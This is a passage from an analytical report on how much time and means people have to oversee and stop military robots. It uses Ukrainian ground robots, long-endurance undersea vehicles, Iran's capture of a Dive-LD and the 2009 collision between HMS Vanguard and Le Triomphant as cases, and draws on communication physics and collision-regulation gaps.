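Onboard navigation lets the robot steer without a link, so link delay no longer matters for steering. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine’s Drone Innovations* (2025) describes drones that track their own movement with inertial sensors or find their position by using AI to interpret camera images. People exercise their veto before departure, when they choose the route and the rules, and can use it again only if contact returns. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a robot carrying drinking water, but it is much harder to accept for one carrying a machine gun.

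### Armed robots

A robot's driving speed does not affect how fast its gun works. A heavy machine-gun bullet covers 300 metres in well under half a second and cannot be stopped once fired, so any human check has to come before the shot. With a two-second video delay, the operator is also aiming at a scene that is two seconds old, and a soldier may have dropped his rifle since then.

In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in Kharkiv region, using only robots and drones. The Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield* calls a Ukrainian attack that month the country's first documented all-robot assault. Officers used such attacks partly to test whether the machines could withstand jamming, cross rough ground and work together, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. A Ukrainian staff officer quoted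 there says that one such attack panicked the Russians, but he was on the attacking side. The US Army's assessment of Khartiia's assault, as Bidochko summarises it, was more restrained, and recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones and giving engineers robotic tools for breaching obstacles.

Late in 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade used a robot with a heavy machine gun, the Droid TW 12.7, to hold a position for about six weeks. The robot covered a village crossroads that Russian troops regularly tried to attack through. It fired on them several times, and they never got past.

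Accounts conflict on how it did this. The Insider reports that operators sent it out each morning and brought it back each evening. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* describes what is almost certainly the same robot on a 45-day mission, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. The difference matters because a fault can go unnoticed for much longer on a robot that stays out for two days than on one inspected every night. In either case the robot was under remote control, so its deployment is evidence that a person can hold a position from a distance, but provides little evidence about whether software could.

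The largest reported attack came in November 2026 near Lyman, in Donetsk region. Russian Telegram channels counted 28 robots and said Russian forces had repelled them, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Two of the robots had automatic grenade launchers, 18 had anti-tank weapons and eight carried explosives to blow themselves up. These figures come only from the Russian side, but the outcome is more credible because Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also concedes that Russian drones won. Axe thinks the defeat will not matter much, since Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

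### Whether stopping is safe

Stopping a robot protects other people from it but leaves it exposed to attack. Russian drones monitor the roads, and a stationary vehicle there is an easy target. CEPA's *Ukraine’s Drone War Comes Down to Earth* reports that destroyed robots litter the roads to the city of Kostyantynivka after ambushes on their supply runs. On this view, a stopped robot is not in a safe state.

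The objection is right that the robot may be lost, but a burnt-out cargo robot does no further harm, which is all that a safe state requires. The loss also tends not to spread. One wounded soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days while his side lost six robots trying to reach him. A seventh carried him out on a journey of 64 kilometres, the last 37 of them after a mine had damaged a wheel. The seventh attempt was possible because there was another robot to send. Spare robots are therefore also a form of slack, and Ukraine has bought a great many of them.

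Drivers also stop on purpose. Watling describes aerial drones watching over a supply robot so that it can halt or pull into cover if the enemy spots it. Stopping is risky in the middle of a road but may be the best choice under trees.

Stopping is unsafe when the robot is carrying a wounded soldier. He may be bleeding, and Watling found that it often takes two to three hours to reach a medical post after the robot arrives. During the 12-hour evacuation near Pokrovsk, an FPV drone hit the robot, which briefly lost contact. The soldier survived, but if the link had stayed down, a robot programmed to wait for it could have left him on the road.

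Stopping a robot also does nothing about the weapons it has already left behind. Tencore's chief executive told The Insider that a single robot laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before the Russians destroyed it. Those mines stay dangerous whatever happens to the robot. Stopping also does not make a robot packed with hundreds of kilograms of explosives safe to approach.

Coupling also looks tighter to the soldiers waiting for supplies than to the robots' operators. In Ukraine's 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots make up to 90% of deliveries. Losing one robot delays a load, but if jamming halts them all, soldiers at the front start to use up their water and ammunition. Heavy aerial drones can make some of the deliveries instead, and already bring almost everything to some positions. But many of those drones also need radio or satellite links, so the same jamming could stop both.

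### People close to the robot

Unlike most undersea vehicles and satellites, land robots work among people. Soldiers of both sides may be a few hundred metres away, and civilians still live in some of the villages. Ukrainian units sent a robot with "Grandma, get in!" written on it in Ukrainian to fetch a 77-year-old woman who had set out on crutches and fallen by the roadside. Near Lyman they used another to bring out four elderly villagers. A robot carrying a gun on the same roads would have civilians like these in its field of view.

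An attack in Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025 suggests that the slow movement of ground robots offers some protection. Ukrainian operators blew open the entrance of a Russian shelter with one explosive robot and sent a second towards it. The soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign to surrender, and drones led two of them away to captivity. The soldiers had far more time to signal, and the operators far more time to see the sign, than an artillery shell or a diving drone would have allowed.

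This depended on a person watching and willing to hold back. It also involved a tracked robot carrying a bomb, which has to reach its target before it can do harm. Once a robot with a machine gun is in range, its slow movement no longer provides a delay, and only the operator's decision can keep a mistaken identification from causing a death. People nearby can sometimes rescue a failing robot, as the wounded soldiers did by cleaning its camera, but approaching an armed robot that is malfunctioning under fire is too dangerous to count as a safeguard.

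### Whether jamming will move decisions on board

If the link keeps failing, designers have a reason to build robots that need it less. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, lists overcoming jamming among the reasons Russia and Ukraine want AI in their drones. The worry is that as jamming improves, designers will shift more and more decisions from the operator to the machine, until the slack that human control provides is gone.

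So far, the decisions shifting from operators to the robots are mostly about driving. Bidochko lists the current priorities as navigating without GPS, spotting hazards, and continuing or returning after losing the link to the operator. The Snake Island Institute found that front-line units want much the same. They were asking for minimal autonomy on routine supply and evacuation runs, and for simpler controls for remote gun turrets, which jam and lose their alignment, but were not pursuing full AI control.

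Experience with aerial drones also gives some reason for caution about automated attack. FPV pilots can use pixel lock, software that keeps the drone aimed at a chosen patch of the video image and guides it in. An experienced commander told Watling that his pilots would never use it if they could keep their video, because it made them much less effective against most targets.

This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because the commander's preference holds only while the video feed works, and jamming is meant to cut it. He also based his preference on the software's poor performance, which better software can fix. Cost limits autonomy too. RAND points out that the computing power needed to drive across a battlefield makes a robot more expensive, and Ukraine needs robots it can afford to lose. But CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous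 Warfare* describes compact modules for navigation and target recognition that fit many kinds of machine, including gun turrets on ground robots. If these modules become cheap, cost will limit autonomy less.

A shortage of operators is also a reason to give the machines more autonomy. Each additional robot or drone still generally needs its own operator, according to Bidochko, and large fleets will need software that lets one person supervise several. Fewer operators would be needed, but each would face a queue of alerts from several machines, which having one operator per robot avoids.

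Designers can keep much of the slack by letting a robot that loses its link drive but not fire. A robot driving itself home with its gun locked does nothing that needs a human veto. The temptation to let it keep firing will be greatest where no infantry are close enough to take over. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot engaged targets with a machine gun and an AI-assisted targeting system. The gun was remotely operated, so a person could refuse to fire as long as the link held. If the link had failed, a robot with a locked gun would have been useless to the mission, and commanders who plan more such raids will have a strong reason to ask for one that can keep shooting.

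## Why slow undersea vehicles can still be out of human reach

A driver in Ukraine who loses contact with a supply robot knows at once because the video stops. An underwater vehicle usually sends no video and is normally silent for most of a mission, so its operator can't tell from the silence whether it is working, stuck or lost.

Underwater vehicles are slower than ground robots on a good road. The autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV, much the same as a UUV) in *A Methodology for Characterizing Underwater Radiated Noise from Submerged Electric Vehicles* (2026) travels at about 1 to 2.9 metres per second, between a slow walk and a jog. But an order has to reach the vehicle before people can correct it, so low speed alone does not guarantee that they have time to step in.

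### What gets through seawater

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A wave falls to about 37% of its strength over roughly 250/√f metres, where f is its frequency in hertz. At one megahertz that distance is 25 centimetres, and a metre of water leaves less than 2% of the signal. At 30 hertz it is about 46 metres, which is enough to reach a submerged vehicle. But Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) that such low frequencies need enormous antennas and carry only a few bits per minute. Satellite navigation also uses radio, so a submerged vehicle has to work out its position by other means.

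Light carries far more data but typically reaches only 10 to 20 metres in ocean water, and much less in murky coastal water.

The remaining option is sound, which at frequencies of 1 to 10 kilohertz can travel tens or even hundreds of kilometres, according to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), but carries only tens to hundreds of bits per second. At 100 bits per second, a 250-character status report takes 20 seconds to send and a 100-kilobyte photograph takes more than two hours. An operator can therefore receive a fault report but cannot look around through the vehicle's camera.

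Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a signal takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 kilometres. A message and its reply take 13 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 20 metres. Most operators could tolerate that delay in open water.

The bigger drawback for a navy is that an enemy can hear the sound too. *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (2025) describes how engineers can hide a message by spreading its energy over a wide band of frequencies, so that it blends into the background noise, or by sending it at low power. However, a quieter message is also harder for the intended receiver to pick up. Even a working link may not be worth using, because some messages add little to a group's task or even get in its way (*Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative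 Multi-AUV Systems*, 2026).

### The wait for the next contact

The travel time of sound matters much less than the wait until the vehicle surfaces or comes within range of a relay. These are the longest delays for a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second:

| What the order waits for | Longest delay | Distance covered meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Sound crossing 10 km | 6.7 seconds | 10 metres |
| The next contact, on a 12-hour schedule | 12 hours | 65 kilometres |
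| The end of a 10-day mission | 10 days | 1,300 kilometres |

On the 12-hour schedule, when a fault occurs at a random moment, the next contact is six hours away on average, over 3,000 times as long as the acoustic signal takes to arrive. A faster acoustic link would therefore help little unless it also let people contact the vehicle more often.

Two US Navy officers, Landreth and Pfau, argue that the continuous control used for aerial drones will not carry over to underwater vehicles. They expect a submarine's crew to control its nearby UUVs and receive only occasional status updates from those farther away.

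Their model also shows why a navy might accept this. With one crew for each vehicle in use, a submarine with eight UUVs and four crews could scan 240 miles a day. If each crew supervised up to three vehicles, the submarine could scan 659 miles a day, and with fully autonomous vehicles, two crews could do the same work. Landreth and Pfau assumed these ratios of crews to vehicles rather than measuring them. They also assumed that the fully autonomous vehicles could still receive commands, which is true only within range of a link.

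A relay can shorten the wait. In a scenario from Strachan's *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (2026), a large vehicle detects a submarine and releases a smaller vehicle to surface and radio the report, so that the large vehicle doesn't have to surface or transmit. Two companies demonstrated this kind of relay in 2022. In *Empirical characterization of the Translational acoustic-RF communication channel*, Mathew, Reddy and Srinivas (2026) tested a more direct method, in which a radar above the water reads tiny vibrations that an underwater loudspeaker makes on the surface. They tested it in a pool, with the loudspeaker only 50 to 70 centimetres down.

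Both methods bring reports up, but an operator who wants to stop the vehicle also needs a way to send an order down. Navies already broadcast short orders to crewed submarines on very low radio frequencies, and a recall could be a single code word. But the vehicle would have to bring an antenna near the surface to receive it. It could not reply on the same channel, so its operators would not know whether it had turned back.

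### How long the largest vehicles stay away

Anduril's Dive-XL can travel more than 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 kilometres) without surfacing, according to *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* (Fletcher, 2026). The US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose it in March 2026 for a programme to develop vehicles that stay underwater for long periods. Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy’s Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* reports that Australia is spending A$1.7 billion on a related vehicle, the Ghost Shark, with payloads chosen by the Australian navy.

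Strachan reports that the Guardian, a fuel-cell vehicle from Cellula Robotics, has a range of 5,000 kilometres and can stay submerged for 45 days. If it covers the full range in that time, it averages about 1.3 metres per second.

Boeing's Orca, another extra-large vehicle for the US Navy, has a diesel generator as well as batteries and has to come up for air to recharge. This makes it easier to detect than the all-electric Dive-XL, but also gives it regular opportunities to communicate that the Dive-XL lacks.

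A vehicle could follow a fixed route for 45 days using fairly simple rules, but the longer it stays out of contact, the more faults and unexpected events those rules have to cover.

### How planners prepare for silence

*Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018) describes a typical mission launched from a ship. The vehicle moves to a safe distance, then waits on the surface, connected by Wi-Fi or satellite, for the operator's permission to dive. Once submerged, it can receive only simple commands by sound, such as a new waypoint, and send basic diagnostic information. It follows its survey route and then surfaces for recovery, or aborts if something unexpected happens, such as a leak. The operator's last decision over a good link is therefore whether to let the vehicle dive, so the best time to catch a mistake in the plan is before giving permission.

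Operators can also set limits before launch. On the vehicle in *Morpheus* (2022), these include a maximum depth and an end time. A mission manager gives the navigation software control for a fixed period and ends the mission when that period runs out. This works like a recall order that needs no communications link, although the operator has to choose the time in advance.

Other rules deal with faults. *Autonomous Reactive Mission Scheduling and Task-Path Planning Architecture for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (2017) proposes software that detects a fault, judges how serious it is, and either aborts or continues within new limits. In an experiment reported in *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026), researchers removed a vehicle's lower rudder and gave it a route with turns too tight for it to follow. Once it was more than three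 metres off the route for five readings in a row, the software flagged a fault and used a language model to work out a response.

That is quick, and no person had to notice the problem. But the healthy vehicle had strayed by up to 2.8 metres, so a moderate current might set off a false alarm. The method also relies on the vehicle's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is wrong, the vehicle can leave its route while the software calculates an error of zero.

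Planners also have to decide what a vehicle should do after a missed contact. A ground robot can stop within seconds of losing its link, but an underwater vehicle has no link for most of its mission, so its software can react only when a scheduled contact fails. It can then retry for a set period, continue until the next scheduled contact, or abort the mission.

When a vehicle misses a scheduled call, it may have broken down, or it may have stayed deep because a ship was overhead. The people waiting must decide whether to send a vessel to look, which could reveal the operation, or wait for a second missed call. Waiting avoids some false alarms, but if calls are due every 12 hours, a vehicle that failed just after calling in will have been out of action for 24 hours before anyone responds.

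### Surfacing, resting on the bottom and returning home

Surfacing is the obvious response to a serious fault because it restores radio contact and lets a ship collect the vehicle, but in hostile waters it also lets an enemy collect it. Iranian forces seized American Saildrones, which operate on the surface, at least twice in 2022, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). They gave up all three drones under American pressure.

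Ice sometimes prevents an undersea vehicle from surfacing. The research vehicle Autosub2 disappeared under an Antarctic ice shelf, and *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses this case to argue for better onboard decisions.

Resting on the bottom hides the vehicle, stops it drifting and saves power, but it works only where the seabed is within the hull's depth limit. The ocean is about 3,700 metres deep on average, and the US Navy required its new extra-large vehicle to dive deeper than 200 metres. A vehicle limited to about that depth could rest on much of the continental shelf, but in the open ocean the pressure would crush it long before it reached the bottom. Marine growth also starts covering sensors within days. If the vehicle cannot rise again, its owners may never learn where it is or what went wrong.

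A vehicle needs propulsion, navigation and energy to return home, and the fault may have affected any of them. The trip back would also take the Guardian about three weeks if it turned around halfway through its 5,000-kilometre range. In hostile waters, an enemy might follow the vehicle to its base or to the ship waiting for it.

For an unarmed survey vehicle, all three options usually count as safe states. They differ mainly in how likely the owner is to recover the vehicle and how likely an enemy is to get it first.

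### Iran's capture of a Dive-LD

On 8 September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had "trapped" an American uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. According to Ali and Brock (2026), in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, the submarine was a Dive-LD, a smaller Anduril vehicle that is 5.8 metres long and can operate for up to ten days without returning to base.

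A US military spokesman gave a less dramatic account, saying the vehicle had been surveying the area and was "essentially dead in the water for more than a day", according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*. He did not explain the fault. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the vehicle had operated in the region for months and for thousands of hours, and that capture was "an expected possibility". At ten days per mission, 2,000 hours would amount to about eight missions.

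Nobody seriously disputes that Iran has the vehicle. Sutton (2026), in *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model*, compared an Iranian photograph with the Dive-LD and found that small details matched, such as the fastenings. The cause of the failure is still unknown. The Iranian and American accounts could both be true, since a vehicle that has stopped working is easy to trap.

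Another possibility is that an attack damaged the vehicle. On 6 September the Guards said they had attacked an American uncrewed submarine trying to enter the strait. A vehicle disabled that day would have been out of action for more than a day by the 8th, so the timing fits. But Binnie notes in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV* that the Guards did not link the two events. They had good reason to advertise a successful attack, so their silence counts somewhat against this explanation.

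The American statement also does not specify when the operators learned of the failure. If they knew at once, they either could not retrieve the vehicle within a day or thought it too risky to try. If they learned later, the vehicle had been drifting while they had no reason to worry. A steady current of half a metre per second would carry a drifting vehicle 43 kilometres in a day. The intervention window's t(act) here includes a ship's journey to the vehicle, so even a perfect radio link might not have saved it.

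In Perrow's terms this was a mild failure. As far as anyone has reported, one machine stopped, nothing else failed with it and nobody was hurt. The main harm is that Iran can now study a largely intact vehicle. Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011 and later claimed to have copied it (Stone and Jeans, 2026, *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*). Any weakness Iran finds in the Dive-LD could also affect other vehicles of the same design, although the US military says this was an older model with no classified sonar or radar.

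The photograph shows the vehicle partly submerged, but it is unclear whether it floated up by itself or the Iranians raised it. If it floated up by design, a feature that helps owners recover a vehicle in friendly waters helped Iran recover this one. For missions near an enemy coast, a navy may prefer that a broken vehicle sink.

### Whether a long mission gives people time

Long missions can give planners time to respond to problems. Landreth and Pfau list seafloor surveys, mine detection and monitoring of undersea cables as work that needs little supervision. A vehicle doing this work can go days without contact and come to no harm if nothing urgent happens. If it develops a slow battery fault that will stop it in two weeks, a contact every 12 hours leaves plenty of time to bring it home.

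Some faults are more urgent. Suppose a compass fault turns a vehicle towards another country's territorial waters, 22 kilometres away. At 1.5 metres per second, it crosses the boundary after about four hours. If it makes contact every 12 hours, people may not have a chance to stop it until eight hours after it crosses. With contact every three hours, they would have at least an hour to understand the problem and respond before it crosses.

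Even that works only if the vehicle stays in contact until it gets an answer. If it reports its position and dives again, people can't send the order until the next contact, which in the worst case comes six hours after the fault. The interval between contacts plus the time people need to respond also has to be no longer than the time-to-effect. By this measure, a ten-day mission may leave people less spare time to intervene than a supply robot's 80-minute trip.

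Commanders may also need to recall a vehicle that is working properly. If two governments agree on a ceasefire an hour after a vehicle's last contact, the vehicle may keep following its old orders for another 11 hours. That could be embarrassing for a survey vehicle and much worse for an armed one. More frequent contacts or a shorter time limit would reduce the risk, but each contact also gives an enemy a chance to find the vehicle. Commanders will therefore be most tempted to allow long silences near hostile coasts, where a late recall could do the most damage.

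## Unseen interactions between undersea vehicles and crewed submarines

A UUV that stays silent near a hostile coast is hard for the enemy to find, but friendly submarines in the same water may not hear it either. These undetected encounters will probably become more common. The Royal Navy (2025) has launched UUVs from a submarine's torpedo tubes in the Mediterranean and recovered them, and wants to use them for reconnaissance, communications and seabed work.

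Perrow's hidden interactions usually begin with a fault. Two submerged vessels can collide while everything aboard both is working.

### Why quiet vessels may not hear each other

Submarine crews rely mostly on passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. Active sonar measures the distance to another vessel by sending out a pulse and timing the echo, but the pulse also reveals the sender. Attack submarines, which hunt other vessels, sometimes accept that risk. AFP's *Nuclear subs didn't know they'd hit each other* (2009) explains that submarines carrying nuclear missiles stay quiet because their job is to remain hidden.

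A listener detects a vessel only if enough of its noise stands out from the background. In decibels, the condition is:

SL − TL − NL + AG ≥ DT

- SL is how loud the vessel is at the source.
- TL is how much the sound weakens on the way.
- NL is the background noise, including the listener's own.
- AG is the gain from combining many underwater microphones.
- DT is the margin the operator or software needs to recognise a signal.

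If sound spreads evenly in all directions, transmission loss rises by 20 decibels each time the distance grows tenfold, so a vessel that is 20 decibels quieter is audible at only a tenth of the distance. A crew that can hear an old submarine five kilometres away would hear one that is 40 decibels quieter only within 50 metres, about a third of the length of a large missile submarine.

Layers of water at different temperatures also bend or block sound. An expert quoted in Time magazine said that sometimes no sound gets through, and that a submarine crew wanting to hide would choose such a place.

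Passive sonar gives a vessel's direction but not its distance, even when the signal is clear. The crew usually work out the distance by tracking how the direction changes over several minutes, often while turning their own boat. A vessel on a collision course is among the hardest to locate this way because its direction barely changes.

A UUV with a small electric motor can be very quiet, and a broken-down UUV drifting underwater makes almost no noise, so passive sonar is little use for detecting it. In 2003, HMS Tireless hit an iceberg on an Arctic patrol, according to a ministerial answer in the Acronym Institute's *Proliferation in Parliament* (2009).

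Many UUVs carry a forward-looking active sonar to avoid obstacles (Fink, Utne and Sørensen, 2025, *Enhanced Underwater AIS for Communication-Based Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*). The sonar might detect a submarine in time, although sound-absorbing tiles on the submarine's hull could weaken the echo. Operators may also want the sonar off near an enemy.

Submarines can also collide with vessels that are not quiet. Merchant ships are usually far louder than submarines, but according to the Ministry of Defence's *Royal Navy statement* (2016), HMS Ambush had a glancing collision with one in July 2016 while submerged on a training exercise off Gibraltar.

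### How navies keep their submarines apart

Since submarines cannot count on hearing each other, allied navies try to keep them apart through waterspace management, which assigns submerged vessels separate areas, depths and times. According to Hydro International's *The Prevention of Mutual Interference Within the Subsea Littoral*, units send their plans in advance to a submarine operating authority, which checks them for conflicts. If it finds one, it reroutes its own and allied submarines or asks the other party to change its plans.

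Unlike air traffic controllers, these authorities work from plans and do not direct vessels as they move. This suits submarines because a crew that stays inside its area never has to transmit its position. Participation in the system is voluntary. A naval witness in Canadian parliamentary proceedings published on openparliament.ca compared the authorities to a referee and said the system had worked very well for at least three or four decades.

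Rival navies do not normally tell each other where their submarines are. Even allies that share submarine locations often leave out their missile submarines. Ploughshares' *Secrecy may have caused nuclear-sub collision* cites NATO sources who said that France, Britain and the United States withhold the locations of their missile submarines from allies.

Civilian undersea vehicles also operate mostly without formal coordination. Hydro International found no international body that oversees non-military underwater traffic, only informal agreements and one-off requests for information. Some universities had placed listening buoys in areas well known for submarine operations, and nobody had told them not to.

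Including a UUV in the system would be simple in principle, but the vehicle can stay in its area only if it knows its position. If its position error grows by 0.5% of the distance travelled, it could be five kilometres off after 1,000 kilometres. It might then enter a submarine's area while its own records place it where the planners wanted it.

### The collision of HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant

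On the night of 3–4 February 2009, two submarines carrying nuclear missiles collided underwater in the Atlantic. The British HMS Vanguard was on patrol. The French Le Triomphant was near the end of a 70-day patrol, according to Milmo (2009) in *So, Admiral, what have you got to say about the nuclear submarine*. Together they carried 265 people and 32 intercontinental missiles.

The impact destroyed the fibreglass dome on the French boat's bow, which housed sonar for detecting other submarines. It also dented and scraped Vanguard, including the outer casing near the missile compartment. Both boats were moving very slowly, nobody was hurt and the reactors were undamaged. Vanguard reached its base in Scotland under its own power on 14 February.

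Neither crew knew what had happened. The French commander surfaced, reported that he had probably hit a shipping container and headed for Brest. When the French told the British, the British replied that they had also had a problem. They inspected Le Triomphant and concluded that the two boats had collided, AFP reported. The governments confirmed the collision publicly on 16 February, after British newspapers had published the story.

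Some officials and analysts blamed the collision on bad luck. Lee Willett, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, called it "an absolute one in a million chance" in HeraldNet's *Nuclear submarines collide in Atlantic*. In *When SSBNs Collide*, the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis (2009) doubted that explanation but admitted he had no better hypothesis.

Missile submarines tend to gather in the same deep, quiet parts of the ocean within range of their targets, according to Milmo, so they share much less water than a map of the Atlantic suggests. AFP's *British, French nuclear subs collide in Atlantic* (2009) reports that a French navy spokesman said the collision was the first such incident in more than 400 patrols. One collision is too few to establish a rate, but one in 400 is far more frequent than one in a million.

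Stephen Saunders, the editor of *Jane's Fighting Ships*, accepted that luck and quiet engineering had played a part but thought the underlying problem was procedural. Hydro International likewise cites France's absence from NATO's waterspace arrangements. However, a NATO spokesman told AFP that the alliance had no role in managing the movements of any member's missile submarines, which weakens that explanation. French naval officials said they already coordinated their attack submarines with allies and kept their missile submarines separate.

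Full French membership would therefore probably have changed nothing. No procedure covered these two boats, so none failed. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded Britain's submarines in 1984, recalled that his French counterpart had proposed sharing patrol information to prevent this kind of accident, but that the two sides never agreed to do so.

Some also suggested a chase. SHINE reported that France's defence minister, Hervé Morin, denied that either navy hunted the other's submarines and blamed the collision on boats that "make less noise than a shrimp". A whistleblower, William McNeilly, later alleged that equipment failures and crew errors aboard Vanguard had contributed, according to The National Interest's *2 Nuclear Missile Submarines Collided (Armed with Hundreds of Nuclear Weapons)*. Outsiders can't test his allegation because the British government withheld most details on national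 security grounds.

The submarines were quiet, their routes were secret, and they favored some of the same waters, which is enough to explain the collision without any equipment failure. In Perrow's terms, the interaction was very complex but fairly loosely coupled. The boats were moving slowly, their hulls were strong, and only the areas that touched were damaged. The collision could have been much worse if it had damaged a reactor. Time reported that radioactive waste might then have spread for miles.

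### How a UUV and a submarine could collide

The first condition for an unseen interaction is that the UUV and the submarine operate in the same waters. A UUV sent to watch a strait or the approaches to a naval base has to go where submarines go. If it belongs to a rival navy, no authority compares its route with the submarines' routes.

An undersea vehicle and a crewed submarine may not detect each other until they are a few hundred metres apart, if at all. If only one detects the other, it has to avoid a vessel that may turn at any moment for unrelated reasons.

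A submarine crew and a UUV can each misidentify the other. A crew hearing a UUV's small electric motor close by could take it for a torpedo, and the UUV's software might label a slow submarine as a whale or a wreck. These mistakes matter because the right response depends on what the object is. A crew that suspects a torpedo will speed up, turn hard and release decoys, all of which would be unnecessary for a drifting container.

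If two vessels meet at the same depth and both dive to avoid each other, they may still be on a collision course. A vehicle that pursues is worse than one that avoids. Suppose a UUV is programmed to follow submarines and a crew turns away from it. The vehicle turns to keep up, and the crew now hear a contact that copies every turn, as a homing torpedo does. They manoeuvre harder and the vehicle follows. This is a feedback loop of the kind on Perrow's list, and neither side's designers would find it by testing their own vessel alone.

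A 20-tonne undersea vehicle that hits a submarine at a closing speed of 4.1 metres per second has about as much kinetic energy as a family car at 54 km/h. A hull built to withstand deep-sea pressure should survive that impact. Rudders, propellers and sonar domes are more delicate, and a jammed rudder is dangerous when the submarine is deep.

After a collision, each side has to guess what the other intended. In 2009 a commander could surface and report, and two allied navies could compare accounts, but a wrecked UUV cannot report anything. Its owners may not notice the loss until it misses a scheduled contact, and they may not want to admit that it was there. The submarine's government may be just as unwilling to reveal where its boat was. The crew on board know only that something struck them, which could be an accident, a clumsy attempt to follow them or an attack.

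### A meeting at 500 metres

Suppose a submarine and a UUV approach head-on at the same depth, each at 4 knots. Their combined speed is 8 knots, or 4.1 metres per second. If they detect each other at 500 metres, they would collide 122 seconds later. The delays in this table are illustrative, and the last column is the intervention window, W.

| Who reacts | Link | Understanding and deciding | Manoeuvre | W |
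|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator ashore, with the next contact in six hours | 6 hours | 90 s | 20 s | about −6 hours |
| Operator on a ship 10 km away, using sound | 35 s | 90 s | 20 s | −23 s |
| The submarine's crew | none | 60 s | 45 s | 17 s |
| The UUV's software | none | 10 s | 20 s | 92 s |

A distant operator cannot help, and an operator on a nearby ship would act too late even with a working acoustic link. The submarine's crew can barely get clear, and only if they make no mistakes. The software has time to spare, but only if it has recognised the submarine as a submarine. If detection occurs at 100 metres, contact follows 24 seconds later and W is negative for all four.

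Slowing down helps less than on land. At a combined 4 knots, the time to contact doubles to about four minutes, and the operator on the nearby ship has over a minute and a half to spare. But slower vessels are usually quieter, so they may detect each other later and lose some of the time they gained.

### What the collision regulations require

The 1972 international collision regulations (COLREGs) were written for ships on the surface. In *Contemporary Legal Challenges Posed by Unmanned Maritime Systems in the Underwater Environment*, Commodore Ian Park, head of the Royal Navy's legal branch, sets out how they might apply to a UUV.

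The regulations apply to vessels, which they define as craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". A large UUV that carries cargo or weapons fits this definition more easily than a small one that carries only its own sensors, though both usually operate underwater. When China seized an American UUV in December 2016, the Pentagon called the vehicle a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded its return. A government that claims this immunity for its UUVs will find it awkward to argue that they are exempt from the duties of vessels.

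One of those duties is to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and all other suitable means. A UUV has no crew aboard, so its sensors and software must keep the lookout. The Royal Navy's guiding principle is that the total awareness must equal or exceed that of a crewed vessel of similar size and purpose. This rule is sensible for uncrewed surface boats but less reassuring for UUVs, because they have few crewed equivalents and because Vanguard and Le Triomphant collided even though their crews presumably met the standard.

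The regulations contain no rule for which way submerged vessels should turn to avoid each other. On the surface, two powered ships meeting head-on must each turn to starboard, but that rule applies only when they can see each other, which submerged vessels practically never can. There is also no rule for which vessel should dive and which should rise. Commander Dermot Mulholland, a Canadian naval officer, told a parliamentary committee that if two submerged boats do not know that they share the same water, "there is no procedure for them".

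### Why a navy may refuse to identify its vehicles

Ships avoid each other partly by broadcasting their identity and position by radio, through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). An underwater version uses JANUS, an open NATO communications standard, to send the sender's type, position, course and depth by sound. Fink and colleagues propose adding the planned route, the turning radius and the uncertainty in the position, and sending updates more often when a collision is more likely.

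These messages reduced the estimated chance of losing navigational control on a mission from 0.14 to 0.05. The estimates come from two networks of linked probabilities, one for a vehicle with sensors alone and one for a vehicle that also receives the messages.

Most of that improvement comes from the model's assumption that a vehicle relying on sensors alone makes the wrong avoidance decision one time in ten, even when everything works. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption. Without it, both figures would be about 0.05, nearly all of which comes from another estimate, a 5% chance that the software combines its data wrongly. The study is a reasonable argument for testing the idea at sea, but it does not measure how many collisions the messages would prevent.

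The existing messages would also need to give depth more precisely. They give it to the nearest metre near the surface but in 75-metre steps farther down, which is several times the height of a submarine. Two deep vessels could report different depths and still collide.

A navy's main objection is that any broadcast can reveal a vehicle's position. Encryption hides the contents of a message but not the sound, and a series of messages reveals the vehicle's route. If the UUV came from a submarine, the route may lead back to the submarine. According to Reynolds, Rear Admiral William Merz, who headed US submarine operations from the middle of the Pacific to the Suez Canal, told a conference in Yokohama that the build-up of submarines had led to something like "air traffic control without any control". Merz wanted technology to help, but warned that a global management system could defeat the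 purpose of having stealthy submarines.

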